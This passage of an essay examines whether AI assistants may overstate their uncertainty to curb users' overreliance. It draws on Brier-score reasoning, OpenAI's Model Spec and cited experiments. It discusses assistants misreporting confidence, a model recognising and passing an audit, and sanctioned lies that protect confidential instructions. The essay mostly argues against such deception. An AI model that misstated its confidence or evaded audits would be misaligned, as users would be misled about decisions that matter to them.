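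The reply is that an assistant seldom knows a user's break-even point. Suppose each user has $200,000 at stake, in possible gain and loss combined, and users' break-even points are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the assistant is 90% confident but states 60%, it changes the decisions of the 30% of users whose break-even points lie between those figures. They lose $30,000 each on average, which is $9,000 per user across the whole group, or 4.5% of the amount at stake. In general, the average loss as a share of the amount at stake is half the squared difference between stated and actual confidence. Misreporting adds the full squared difference to the expected Brier penalty, so under these assumptions the score does track harm to decisions.

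Even if the assistant knew the break-even point, it would have no reason to misreport its confidence. If users believe the stated figure and act on it, the true figure leads each of them to the choice the assistant considers best, and a false one can do no better. A defender of strategic hedging therefore has to deny one of two assumptions, neither of which can be settled with the Brier score. One is that users take the figure at face value. The other is that only a good financial outcome matters, and not also whether users made up their own minds.

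The formula also applies only to confidence stated as a number. "I'm not sure, but it might be risky" gives no value for p, so an objection to that answer has to start from what the words mean.

### The deception argument

A speaker who says "I'm not sure" makes a claim about their own state of mind. If an assistant is nearly certain but says, "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of France is Paris", its claim to be unsure is false. Saying so to make someone believe it is a lie by any ordinary definition, even though the answer is correct.

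At 90% confidence, the claim is less clearly false. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of being wrong can fairly say they aren't sure, and if being sure means having no real doubt, the hedged restaurant answer is literally true. This is probably the best defence of the inflated hedge against the charge of lying.

The defence is weaker against the charge of misleading users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gave "I'm not sure" and "I don't know" as sample phrases for when the assistant has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for when it has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. An assistant that is 90% confident of a loss has a leading guess, so "I'm not sure" is the wrong phrase by this vocabulary. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment likewise took a hedge as a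 sign that the system had trouble with the question.

"It might fail" raises a different problem. An assistant that is 90% confident of failure can say it truthfully, as it could at 20% or 99%. But a listener assumes that an adviser who could make a stronger and more useful statement would have made it, and infers that the adviser can't. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it. One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can take it back without contradiction. "It might fail, and in fact I'm almost certain it will" is coherent, while "I'm not sure it will fail, and in fact I'm sure it will" is contradictory. So an assistant that is 90% confident but says only "it might fail" hasn't lied, but it has let the user draw a false conclusion about its confidence.

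Some people think misleading is less serious than lying, because the listener draws the false conclusion and could have asked a further question. A user told "it might fail" could ask how likely that is, and an honest assistant would say 90%. But the original answer gives the user no reason to ask. In the trivia experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a hedge led people to look the answer up, but looking it up can't reveal that the speaker was more confident than it sounded. And an assistant that chose weak wording to make the user underestimate its confidence can't excuse itself by saying that the user drew the false conclusion.

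Politeness is the hardest case for a strict rule. A colleague who says "I wonder whether that's the best use of your savings" may be expressing firm disapproval. If both people know the convention, the weak wording still conveys the colleague's actual confidence. Nobody acquires a false belief, so people who hold this view have no reason to forbid the phrase.

A shared convention of polite hedging doesn't justify the inflated hedge, because it is hard to see how the hedge could reduce a user's reliance without misleading that user. Users who know that the assistant says "I'm not sure" out of politeness will discount the phrase, so it will no longer reduce their reliance. Users who don't know this will rely on the answer less, but only because the phrase misled them. In the medical experiment, hardly anyone shared such a convention. Japanese speakers may share one, given how Rathi and colleagues'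 participants treated hedges in Japanese. An inflated hedge would then mislead Japanese speakers less, but it would also do less to reduce their reliance.

Another objection applies only to machines. To lie, a speaker must contradict its own belief, and it is doubtful whether a language model has beliefs. Gani and colleagues found that even a model's internal confidence depends on how it is measured. On this reasoning, nobody can accuse a model of deception for saying "I'm not sure", because the statement can't be shown to be false.

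But a developer can deceive users through a model even if the model has no mind. A developer who pairs each confidence score with a more doubtful phrase knows the score and expects the user to believe the phrase. An auditor could also test for inflated hedging without settling whether the model has beliefs. The auditor could ask the assistant for a probability in a separate conversation where no decision depends on it, then compare that figure with the assistant's wording when a user is about to invest. If the assistant gives 90% in one conversation and "I'm not sure" in the other, given the same facts, its wording depends on something other than its estimate. The test would miss small differences, and a model that recognised the audit could pass it, but the test would catch a systematic policy of inflating hedges.

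Tests like this need a published standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A published standard matters more for hedges than for most behaviour, because a user who sees one answer cannot tell that it understates the assistant's confidence. There is also more to gain from holding a developer to a standard than a single adviser, and more data with which to enforce it, because a developer who softens forecasts applies the same adjustment to every user of the model, while an adviser affects only a few clients.

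### The respect argument

Users usually combine advice with what they already know, and to do that they need to know how strong the advice is. Suppose the user knows, but the assistant does not, that the friend ran an earlier restaurant at a profit. If such a record is twice as common among owners who succeed the second time as among those who fail, the user should halve the odds of failure. If the assistant says failure is 90% likely, the odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. If it says 60%, the odds fall from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, a probability of 43%.

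With $50,000 to lose and $150,000 to gain, the user should stay out at 82% and invest at 43%. The user reasons correctly from private knowledge, as people who worry about deference would hope, but still makes the wrong decision because the assistant had already reduced the figure without saying so, and the calculation in effect counts the doubt twice.

This argument doesn't depend on the assistant being right. Even if the restaurant thrived, the user could fairly complain on learning that the assistant had privately decided how much its opinion should count. Deciding how far to trust an adviser is part of making one's own decision. An assistant that understates its confidence takes over that part while appearing to leave the whole decision to the user.

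The natural objection to this view is that users might agree to strategic hedging. Someone who knows they defer too easily could tell the assistant, "Don't sound too sure of yourself, I want to think this through." People accept gentler wording from doctors and friends, and it would be odd to say they may not ask software for it.

The respect argument allows users to ask for softer answers, because it rules out only secret softening. A user who has asked for softer answers knows to read them that way and can ask for the plain estimate at any time. If the user knows the exact rule, such as "I report two-thirds of my confidence", they can work backwards from 60% to 90%. The protective effect then shrinks, as it does with politeness, because users can undo an adjustment they know about. Some of the effect may remain, because people may be less influenced by "60%" even when they know it means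 90%. No experiment described here has tested that.

General consent is less convincing. A user who accepted terms of service under which the assistant "may adjust its tone for your benefit" would still not know that a particular "I'm not sure" meant 90% confidence. The clause might even make honest hedges harder to use, because the user could no longer take any hedge at face value.

### What OpenAI's rules required in 2025

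The October 2025 *Model Spec* is a useful test of the view because it turns OpenAI's general ideas about honesty into instructions with worked examples. In it, OpenAI told the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user would find the information surprising or consequential. A 90% chance of losing one's savings is surely consequential. Under the heading "Do not lie", the company also barred untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding. The assistant can therefore break the rule by saying "I'm not sure" when it is sure, or by saying only "it might fail" when it thinks failure is likely.

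A separate rule, "Don't have an agenda", barred the assistant from steering users to pursue its own aims. The rule's examples of steering included concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints. An assistant that hid its confidence on its own initiative to reduce its influence would be concealing a relevant fact, even if it aimed to leave the user freer. But OpenAI did not discuss that aim, and a defender could reply that an assistant with no view about what the user should choose is hardly steering.

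OpenAI also banned "white lies" told to make people feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the assistant breaks the rule by saying it is sure she will. A rule that forbids overstating confidence to comfort users, for reasons of honesty, should also forbid understating it with an inflated hedge to protect them. The answer OpenAI marked as acceptable includes "I can't predict how she'll respond", which is honest only if the assistant has no useful estimate.

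The *Model Spec* explicitly banned "excessive qualifications" only for questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The ban did not cover a forecast about a restaurant. OpenAI went further in its examples, where it marked a correct answer that opened with "If I remember correctly" as having minor issues. It also marked as a violation an answer about a company takeover that said only that the reasons were hard to know, when the assistant could have reported what the press had suggested.

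The fullest guidance came under "Express uncertainty". As a rule of thumb, the assistant was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect the user's behaviour. It was to consider how uncertain it was and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and to state its doubts more explicitly when the stakes were high.

Under this rule of thumb, the assistant considers the effect on the user when deciding whether to mention its doubt, but the amount of doubt it expresses must still match its estimate. The rule therefore doesn't permit strategic hedging. In the restaurant case the stakes are high, so the assistant should mention the 10% chance that it's wrong, for instance by saying "I expect you to lose this money, though there's a small chance I'm wrong." Saying "I'm not sure, but it might be risky" would express more doubt than the assistant has. A model trained on the rule could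 easily learn to exaggerate its doubt whenever a question involves money, rather than just mention it.

OpenAI also ranked the possible results, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't say when to hedge, because that depends on how far apart the five results are. Suppose they are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Then a hedge is never the best choice. Above 50% confidence a plain answer earns more on average, and below 50% it is better to give no answer. Hedging becomes worthwhile only if a confident mistake is much worse than a hedged one:

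| Value of a confident wrong answer | When a hedge is the best choice |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | Never |
| −5 points | Between 50% and 86% confidence |
| −9 points | Between 50% and 91% confidence |

If the penalty is severe enough, the ranking favours a hedge even at 90% confidence. This is the strongest argument from OpenAI's own rules for hedging the restaurant forecast, and it is compatible with honesty as long as the hedge conveys about 10% doubt. But the same hedge can then accompany different levels of confidence depending on the stakes, which makes it harder for users to learn what the hedge means.

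These rules are in some tension with a strict demand for calibration. By default, the assistant was to express doubt in conversational language and give percentages only if the user or developer asked for them. "I'd put the chance at about 90%" would therefore have gone against the default, although it is the most exact answer. The sample phrases did little more than distinguish having a leading guess from having none, so an assistant that followed them could not have conveyed the difference between 75% and 90%. That may be acceptable, given how poorly calibrated the stated percentages were in Terranova and colleagues' tests. But if the words are that coarse, the view can rule out only large mismatches, as the accuracy argument also implies.

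OpenAI's list of types of uncertainty includes uncertainty about how the user might act on the information, which is close to the worry behind strategic hedging. An assistant may honestly have this doubt and can say, "I don't know how much weight you'll put on this." But it would mislead the user if it expressed the same doubt as uncertainty about the restaurant.

### Exceptions for developers and secrets

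OpenAI gave each rule a level of authority. "Do not lie" was a user-level default, which explicit instructions could override. It ranked below instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. "Express uncertainty" ranked lower still, as a guideline that context alone could override.

In one example, a developer tells the assistant that it is Fred, a bot built on GPT-4, and that if users ask about GPT-4 it should say it doesn't know or deflect. When a user asks, OpenAI marks as acceptable an answer that begins "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The developer has told the assistant what it is, so the assistant isn't in doubt, and the strict reading of "sure" that might excuse the restaurant hedge doesn't excuse this one. The answer is an inflated hedge, and a lie by ordinary standards. OpenAI added that the assistant should comply without trying to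 police the truth, and that developers who use its output to mislead people may be violating the company's usage policies, which shifts responsibility for the deception to the developer.

Other exceptions protected secrets. If a straight answer would reveal information that a higher-level rule protected, the assistant was to answer as if it had never known the information. OpenAI reasoned that a refusal can itself give the secret away. Someone trying to extract a confidential instruction could guess one word at a time and treat each refusal as confirmation.

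| Answer OpenAI marked as acceptable | What it hides | OpenAI's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It sounds like it could be the start of a phrase" | The phrase is in the assistant's confidential instructions | Lie of omission |
| "NO", when asked whether it has seen the phrase recently | The same | Lie of commission |
| "I'm not aware of any such applications" | A way to make a chemical weapon | Lie of omission |

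The answer about the phrase is true but weak, like "it might fail", so calling it an omission makes sense. The answer about chemicals is harder to call an omission. If the assistant does know of such an application, "I'm not aware of any" is a false statement about its own knowledge, which is a lie of commission by OpenAI's definition. The label matters because OpenAI ranked omission as better than commission, and an inflated first-person hedge would be treated just as leniently.

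None of these exceptions supports lying to someone for their own benefit. The chemical answer protects possible victims, and the others protect confidential information. OpenAI limited the confidentiality exception to instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and it expected such cases to be extremely rare. Strategic hedging would have to apply to ordinary advice, and it is justified entirely by the user's own good. The closest example is the white lie about the girlfriend, which OpenAI forbade.

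The Fred example is the more serious precedent, because it depends on who gives the instruction rather than on the lie's purpose. Suppose a company instructs its financial-advice bot to say "I'm not sure" whenever a user seems about to invest. The assistant would not be pursuing its own agenda, and the instruction would be explicit. OpenAI's rule against covert goals required disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", which could mean the developer's consent alone. The rule against lying would therefore apparently allow the assistant to comply, though the usage policies might still forbid the practice, as might OpenAI's commitment not to let its models be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

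That is hard to reconcile with the respect argument. In its 2026 account of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness because this keeps any change "transparent and legible". The change is transparent to whoever gives the instruction, so a user who asks for a different factual stance knows about it, but a user does not know when a developer has asked for false uncertainty. OpenAI made a further promise to users of its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, that customisation would never override any rule above the guideline level. That promise covered "Do not lie" but not "Express uncertainty".

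### The 2026 revision

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger reorganisation on October 29, 2026. The new version has five core values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. This fits the view, since an assistant that claims doubt it doesn't have is not being truthful about its uncertainty.

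Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially unchanged, and explicit instructions can still override user-level principles. The rules are also still a statement of intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them. In its earlier account, OpenAI had listed expressing calibrated uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques.

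The revision also bears on the respect argument. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

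OpenAI wrote this about interpreting people's wishes, so applying it to hedges is an extension. Still, an assistant that exaggerates its uncertainty has also made a private prediction that the user would defer too much if they heard the real figure. It then acts on that prediction without giving the user a chance to correct it.

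## The view that confidence may be understated to protect the user's judgment

A defender of strategic hedging can admit that the assistant is making a prediction about the user, and argue that the prediction is usually right. If most people would hear "90%" and stop thinking, a developer who wants them to keep thinking has a reason to have the assistant say something weaker. The argument has five premises:

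1. People give an assistant's confident statements more weight than those statements deserve.
2. That weight displaces reasoning people would otherwise do for themselves.
3. Understating confidence brings the reasoning back.
4. Users gain more from this than they lose by hearing a less accurate forecast.
5. No honest method does as well.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. But they only need to hold in the cases where the assistant would hedge, not for every user and question.

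### Whether people trust assistants too much

There is good evidence that people trust assistants too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary.

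Each student had five conversations. In the first four, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about, and it was right about half the time. In one experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In another, 128 students never saw it. The table gives the results for the fifth conversation.

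| Assistant's record | Adopted its answer, with feedback | Confidence shift, with feedback | Adopted its answer, no feedback | Confidence shift, no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 95% | 48 points | 90% | 46 points |
| Right half the time | 80% | 30 points | 88% | 43 points |
| Always wrong | 61% | 19 points | 89% | 45 points |

The largest shift, 48 points, came from an assistant that had always been right. But without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row moved students almost as far. Feedback greatly reduced that assistant's influence, but most students still adopted its answer. Students mostly started out trusting the assistant and lost trust only when they saw it fail.

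The students in these two experiments were easy to sway because they had felt unsure about the last question. So Jones and colleagues ran a third experiment with 420 students, in which the last question was one each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong still talked 48% of students out of a correct answer.

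None of this shows that confident wording is to blame, because the researchers never varied how sure the assistant sounded. The third experiment suggests that the arguments matter more. Some students saw only a one-line message stating "the correct answer", without reasons. The message was highly confident but persuaded only 17% of students, compared with 42% for a conversation. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" before giving its full arguments may therefore keep much of its influence.

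*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. In the study, 320 people made judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the extremely persuasive style produced a smaller increase. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Toning down the style therefore would not have solved the problem, since neutral explanations increased reliance the most.

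People can also trust an assistant a great deal without trusting it too much. An assistant that is right about restaurants nine times in ten deserves a lot of trust, unlike the always-wrong assistant. To justify hedging in the restaurant case, a defender of this view has to show that users would give a 90% forecast more weight than it deserves.

### Whether deference replaces reasoning

Access to an assistant reduces the work people do themselves. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, 93% of people without the AI searched the internet, compared with 19% of the control group, who had an assistant that never hedged. One participant in a study by Villavicencio and colleagues said they trusted the AI's explanations and "did not feel the need to do further verifications".

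There is weaker evidence that persuasion makes people less likely to be more accurate than the AI. In the explanation study, 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who also read a persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. That difference could be due to chance.

But people use assistants in large part to save work, and someone who asks for the capital of a country without checking the answer loses nothing of value. The argument for hedging is stronger for decisions that depend on the user's own priorities. An assistant can estimate how likely the restaurant is to fail, but it can't determine how much the friendship is worth or how well the user could live with the loss. If a confident forecast of failure stopped the user from thinking about those questions, it would displace reasoning that the assistant can't do for them.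 The experiments so far don't measure this effect because they use questions with a correct answer.

### Whether understating confidence brings the reasoning back

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) provides the best evidence that understated confidence can help people. In this experiment, 300 novices judged from images how likely each white blood cell was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgments with the true answer shown after each, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each, and finally 180 with no AI or feedback.

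The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. A third of the participants saw its original probabilities. These were too cautious for such an accurate system because the researchers had trained it on people's probability judgments. Another third saw the same probabilities corrected to be well calibrated, which moved them much closer to 0% or 100%. The rest saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

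Only the cautious version improved people's calibration. At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their judgments were at most 10% or at least 90%. The cautious figures made these judgments less extreme, and participants' calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The error stayed about the same in the other two groups.

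This result is encouraging for defenders of strategic hedging, because participants' judgment was better calibrated after they stopped using an AI that understated its confidence, but not after they stopped using one that reported it accurately. But the improvement was narrow. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no sign that understated confidence helped more. Participants also didn't learn which cells were hard to judge, and seem instead to have become less certain about all of them.

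The participants, who had been too sure of themselves, seem to have copied the AI's lower confidence more than they reasoned independently. The researchers attribute the benefit to the match between the display and the learner, so people who already doubted themselves too much might become worse calibrated after seeing the same figures. They tested everyone in a single session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. They write that their result "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty", and recommend keeping the accurate probability available and disclosing any version adjusted for teaching.

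A hedge meant to make people think will also fail with some of them. Villavicencio and colleagues showed people information about the model's uncertainty in three forms, and 21 participants still checked nothing. Some of them said they trusted the AI. Other participants treated the information as a rough cue, not as a measure of reliability. For those users, a small understatement might do nothing, and an assistant would need to exaggerate its doubt considerably to have any effect.

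Even people who think for themselves may not make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which information about the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Leaving users to their own judgment helps only if they can judge correctly in cases the assistant gets wrong.

### What users gain and lose

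By a rough estimate from the medical experiment, a first-person hedge does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 69% of the time. A well-calibrated assistant with 90% confidence is far above that threshold, so understating its confidence can improve decisions only if users would do better to trust it less than its record warrants. That might happen if users took "90%" to mean certainty, which raises the separate question of whether calibration should apply to the assistant's words or to the belief they produce in the user.

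The gain might instead come later, when users judge similar cases by themselves. In the white-blood-cell experiment, the cautious probabilities had a calibration error of 0.036 and the corrected ones 0.005, so someone who took the cautious figures at face value would do worse by 0.031 on each judgment made with the AI. But people who had seen the cautious figures improved by 0.026 more than people who had seen the corrected ones on each judgment made without the AI. As a rough estimate, the understatement helps overall if the improvement lasts and a person makes more than about 1.2 judgments alone for every judgment made with the AI (0.031/0.026).

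A medical student who will have to read slides without help could easily meet that threshold. But someone deciding whether to invest in a friend's restaurant makes that kind of decision perhaps once, and has no later decisions in which to make up for the loss.

A defender can also say that deciding for oneself is valuable in itself, even if the decision turns out worse. Many people would agree, and would resent an assistant that made every choice for them. But that value has to outweigh the loss. With the stakes assumed earlier, a user who invests because of the hedge loses $30,000 on average. Some people might pay that much to make their own decision. The assistant doesn't know whether this user would, but it could ask.

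It is also doubtful that understating confidence protects the user's judgment. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines influence as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. By that definition, an assistant that says "I'm not sure" to make the user discount its forecast is still influencing the user. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses open argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and it classifies deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. An inflated hedge makes the user believe that the assistant is less confident than it is, so by these definitions it replaces open influence on the user's decision with deceptive influence.

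### Whether honest methods do as well

*Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) comes close to proposing strategic hedging, at least in its title. The paper argues that designers should consider how uncertainty shapes people's reliance over time, rather than treat it as just a label on an answer. In its framework, an assistant repeatedly makes recommendations and signals its uncertainty, and the user either accepts each recommendation or spends effort verifying it. Users therefore develop a policy, such as accepting after one signal and verifying after another.

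Doula and colleagues, however, call the signal strategic because users adapt their behaviour to it, not because the assistant exaggerates its doubt to influence them. The signal's effect on users then depends on the feedback they get and on what they gain or lose by verifying answers. A designer can change both without changing the signal.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) describes a pilot with 180 people. The researchers did not change the rule that determined the assistant's signals, but they added feedback after each item and a scoring rule that gave users a reason to choose carefully. People verified more often, and their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations fell by about half.

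The pilot therefore did not test whether misstating uncertainty helps. Even if some signals were inaccurate, the same signalling rule applied with and without the added feedback and scoring, so inaccurate signals cannot explain the improvement. If anything, the result counts against strategic hedging, because an honest change to the setting greatly reduced overreliance. This agrees with the experiments on consistently wrong assistants, where feedback reduced how often people followed the assistant from 89% to 61%.

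Feedback often comes too late. Jones and colleagues mention financial advice as a case where people learn the outcome long after acting on it. The restaurant might take two years to fail, and by then the savings would be gone. An assistant could still show the user how its past forecasts about small businesses turned out, if it had such a record. Another honest option is to be less precise. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes reporting an AI's signal in a few broad bands, with the boundaries chosen to improve decisions, and describes this as "modifying signals without deception". A defender of strategic hedging would have to show that it works better than methods like these, and none of the experiments described here compares them.

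### Epistemic paternalism

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with the information people receive in order to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in his 1991 article *Epistemic Paternalism*. One of his main examples was the law of evidence. Courts often keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury, partly because jurors might give them too much weight. With less evidence, the jurors may reach a more accurate verdict.

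The best analogy for strategic hedging is probably a court that intervenes to protect jurors' judgment when it expects them to overweight a piece of information. If courts may do this to jurors, it is not obvious why an assistant may never do it to a user.

The analogy supports staying silent better than it supports overstating uncertainty. A judge who excludes a conviction doesn't tell the jury that the defendant has a clean record. An assistant doing the same would set out the rent and the terms of the deal and give no forecast. The rules of evidence are also public, and lawyers on both sides can contest how a judge applies them, whereas a user who hears "I'm not sure" can't contest the decision to hedge. Finally, jurors are deciding someone else's fate, which gives the court a reason to intervene that has nothing to do with the jurors' own good. That reason doesn't apply to a user deciding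 what to do with their own savings.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gave the fullest defence of the practice in his 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism*. He calls an intervention epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims to improve their beliefs. He considers such an intervention justified when the epistemic reasons for it do not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and the evidence makes it highly likely that the intervention will leave some people with better beliefs and nobody with worse ones.

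The restaurant hedge fails the standard set even by this defender of paternalism. It leaves a user who would have sensibly weighed the 90% figure with a worse estimate, and does the same to one who knows about the friend's earlier success and adjusts a figure the assistant has already reduced. It also gives every user who believes it a false view of the assistant's confidence. A defender could reply that we should judge a policy by each person's beliefs over many conversations, not by a single answer. That is fair, and it might justify a policy of cautious figures for trainees. But the medical experiment suggests that the average user would be worse off over many conversations with an assistant that is right nine times in ten. The hedge also fails the other condition, because the user's financial interest conflicts with any supposed benefit to their thinking.

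London and Heidari (2023) hold in *Beneficent Intelligence* that an AI system assists people only if it helps them advance the plans and projects that matter to them. They count information among the resources people use to do so, and they warn that an attempt to help can turn out to be unjustified paternalism. On this view, the assistant's 90% estimate is a resource for the user, like money or an accountant's advice. Secretly weakening it gives the user less information to plan with, even if the motive is kind.

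### Consent in advance

Consent would remove the objection that nobody consulted the user, but users who know the exact rule for an adjustment can undo it.

Understating forecasts at random is one way around this. Suppose a user agrees that the assistant will report one in five of its 90% forecasts as 60%, without revealing which ones. If it makes 100 forecasts at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, the user will hear "60%" 120 times. If the assistant is calibrated, 60 of the genuine 60% forecasts and 18 of the understated ones will come true, which is 78 out of 120, or 65%. A user who knows the policy should therefore read "60%" as 65%. The 20 understated forecasts keep most of their protective effect, and the user has consented to the policy without knowing which forecasts it affects.

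People accept arrangements like this in research. Jones and colleagues told their students beforehand that the study required some deception, and afterwards gave them the correct answer to every question they had been asked. Something similar could work for a user who wants to practise forecasting. The assistant could disguise some of its estimates and reveal them at the end of the session.

The policy works much less well when a decision is final. Revealing the assistant's actual estimate before the user invests would defeat the purpose, and revealing it afterward would be cruel. The user might also ask, "Is this one of the forecasts you've softened?" If the assistant must answer truthfully, the policy protects only people who forget to ask. If it may lie, the user has consented to much more than a change of tone. A reasonable agreement would probably exclude decisions that risk large, irreversible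 losses, including the restaurant investment.

### Forecasters and scientists who softened their findings

In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reported that when the US Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Like the restaurant hedge, this understates confidence, because a forecaster who could have been about 95% sure of a dry day claimed to be only 80% sure.

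Silver argued that television forecasters overstate the chance of rain because viewers blame them for unexpected rain but regard unexpected sunshine as a bonus. The bias therefore protected the broadcaster as well as viewers' plans. Developers have a similar motive to make models hedge, since a hedged answer that turns out wrong is easier to excuse than a confident one. This is a reason for some scepticism when a developer claims to be protecting users' judgment.

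The practice withheld useful information from viewers. For a day with a 5% chance of rain, the expected Brier score is 0.0475 if the forecaster states 5% and 0.07 if the forecaster states 20%, which is about 47% worse. An organiser who moves events indoors whenever the stated chance of rain exceeds 10% would have moved them on all of these days, though 19 out of 20 would have stayed dry. Viewers also could not distinguish these days from days when the chance really was 20%.

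The softening by scientists was probably not deliberate. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tended to understate alarming findings because their profession values restraint, which dramatic claims seem to violate. One of their cases was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the models of the time could not represent them.

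The panel stated the omission openly, so it wasn't deceiving readers, but anyone who used the numbers without the caveat would have planned for too little sea-level rise. The panel's next report, in 2013, gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. A sea wall designed for the top of the earlier range would have been 23 centimetres lower than one designed for the top of the later range. The scientists' wording was cautious, but it was risky for people living on the coast to rely on. The restaurant hedge has the same defect, because a user who relies on the assistant's cautious "It might be risky" may take too little care.

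Neither the forecasters nor the scientists were trying to make people think for themselves, so these cases show the harm softening can do but are no evidence of the supposed benefit of strategic hedging.

### The argument applied to the restaurant

The inflated hedge does leave the investor freer in one sense, because "I'm not sure, but it might be risky" puts less pressure on them than "I expect you to lose this money, and I'd put the chance at about 90%." They may feel the decision is still open, talk to the friend again, or pay an accountant to look at the lease.

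Suppose that 100 people face the same choice, that 20 would invest after hearing the 90% forecast, and that 50 would invest after hearing the hedge if they made no further enquiries. To prevent as many investments as the forecast, the hedge would have to prompt at least 30 people to investigate and change their minds. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers searched the internet more often for those answers than for the unhedged ones (34% against 23%). An extra 11 people in 100 would be far too few, even if all of them discovered the truth. People with their savings at stake would probably investigate more than people answering questions for a study. But their question would also be harder to investigate, and the honest forecast might prompt just as much checking, since most people who hear that they have a 90% chance of losing their savings will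 ask further questions.

The user may also want to invest for reasons that have little to do with profit, such as helping a friend through a bad year, and be willing to lose the money. With the accurate forecast, they can still choose to help, perhaps with a smaller sum that they regard as a gift. If the model hedges, they may hand over all their savings, believing the investment is risky but reasonable.

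## The view that influence should be limited without misstating confidence

On the middle view, an assistant may limit its influence as long as the user can see how it does so and everything it says about its confidence is accurate. To leave the investor room to think, it could ask for the investor's own estimate before giving its 90% forecast, show the forecast only on request, or name the assumption most likely to be wrong. It would not change the figure or make a likely loss sound like an ordinary risk. The view is based on two concerns, that people can give advice too much weight and that an inflated hedge misleads them.

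### Making people think before they see the answer

Several of these methods resemble ones doctors use, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules that make them exclude an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Such methods are called cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgments and make people reason. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

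In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended a swap, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In two designs, people immediately saw the recommendation and an explanation, and one of these also showed the AI's percentage confidence whenever that confidence was low. In the first of three forcing designs, people answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. In the second they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third they clicked a button to see it.

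| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

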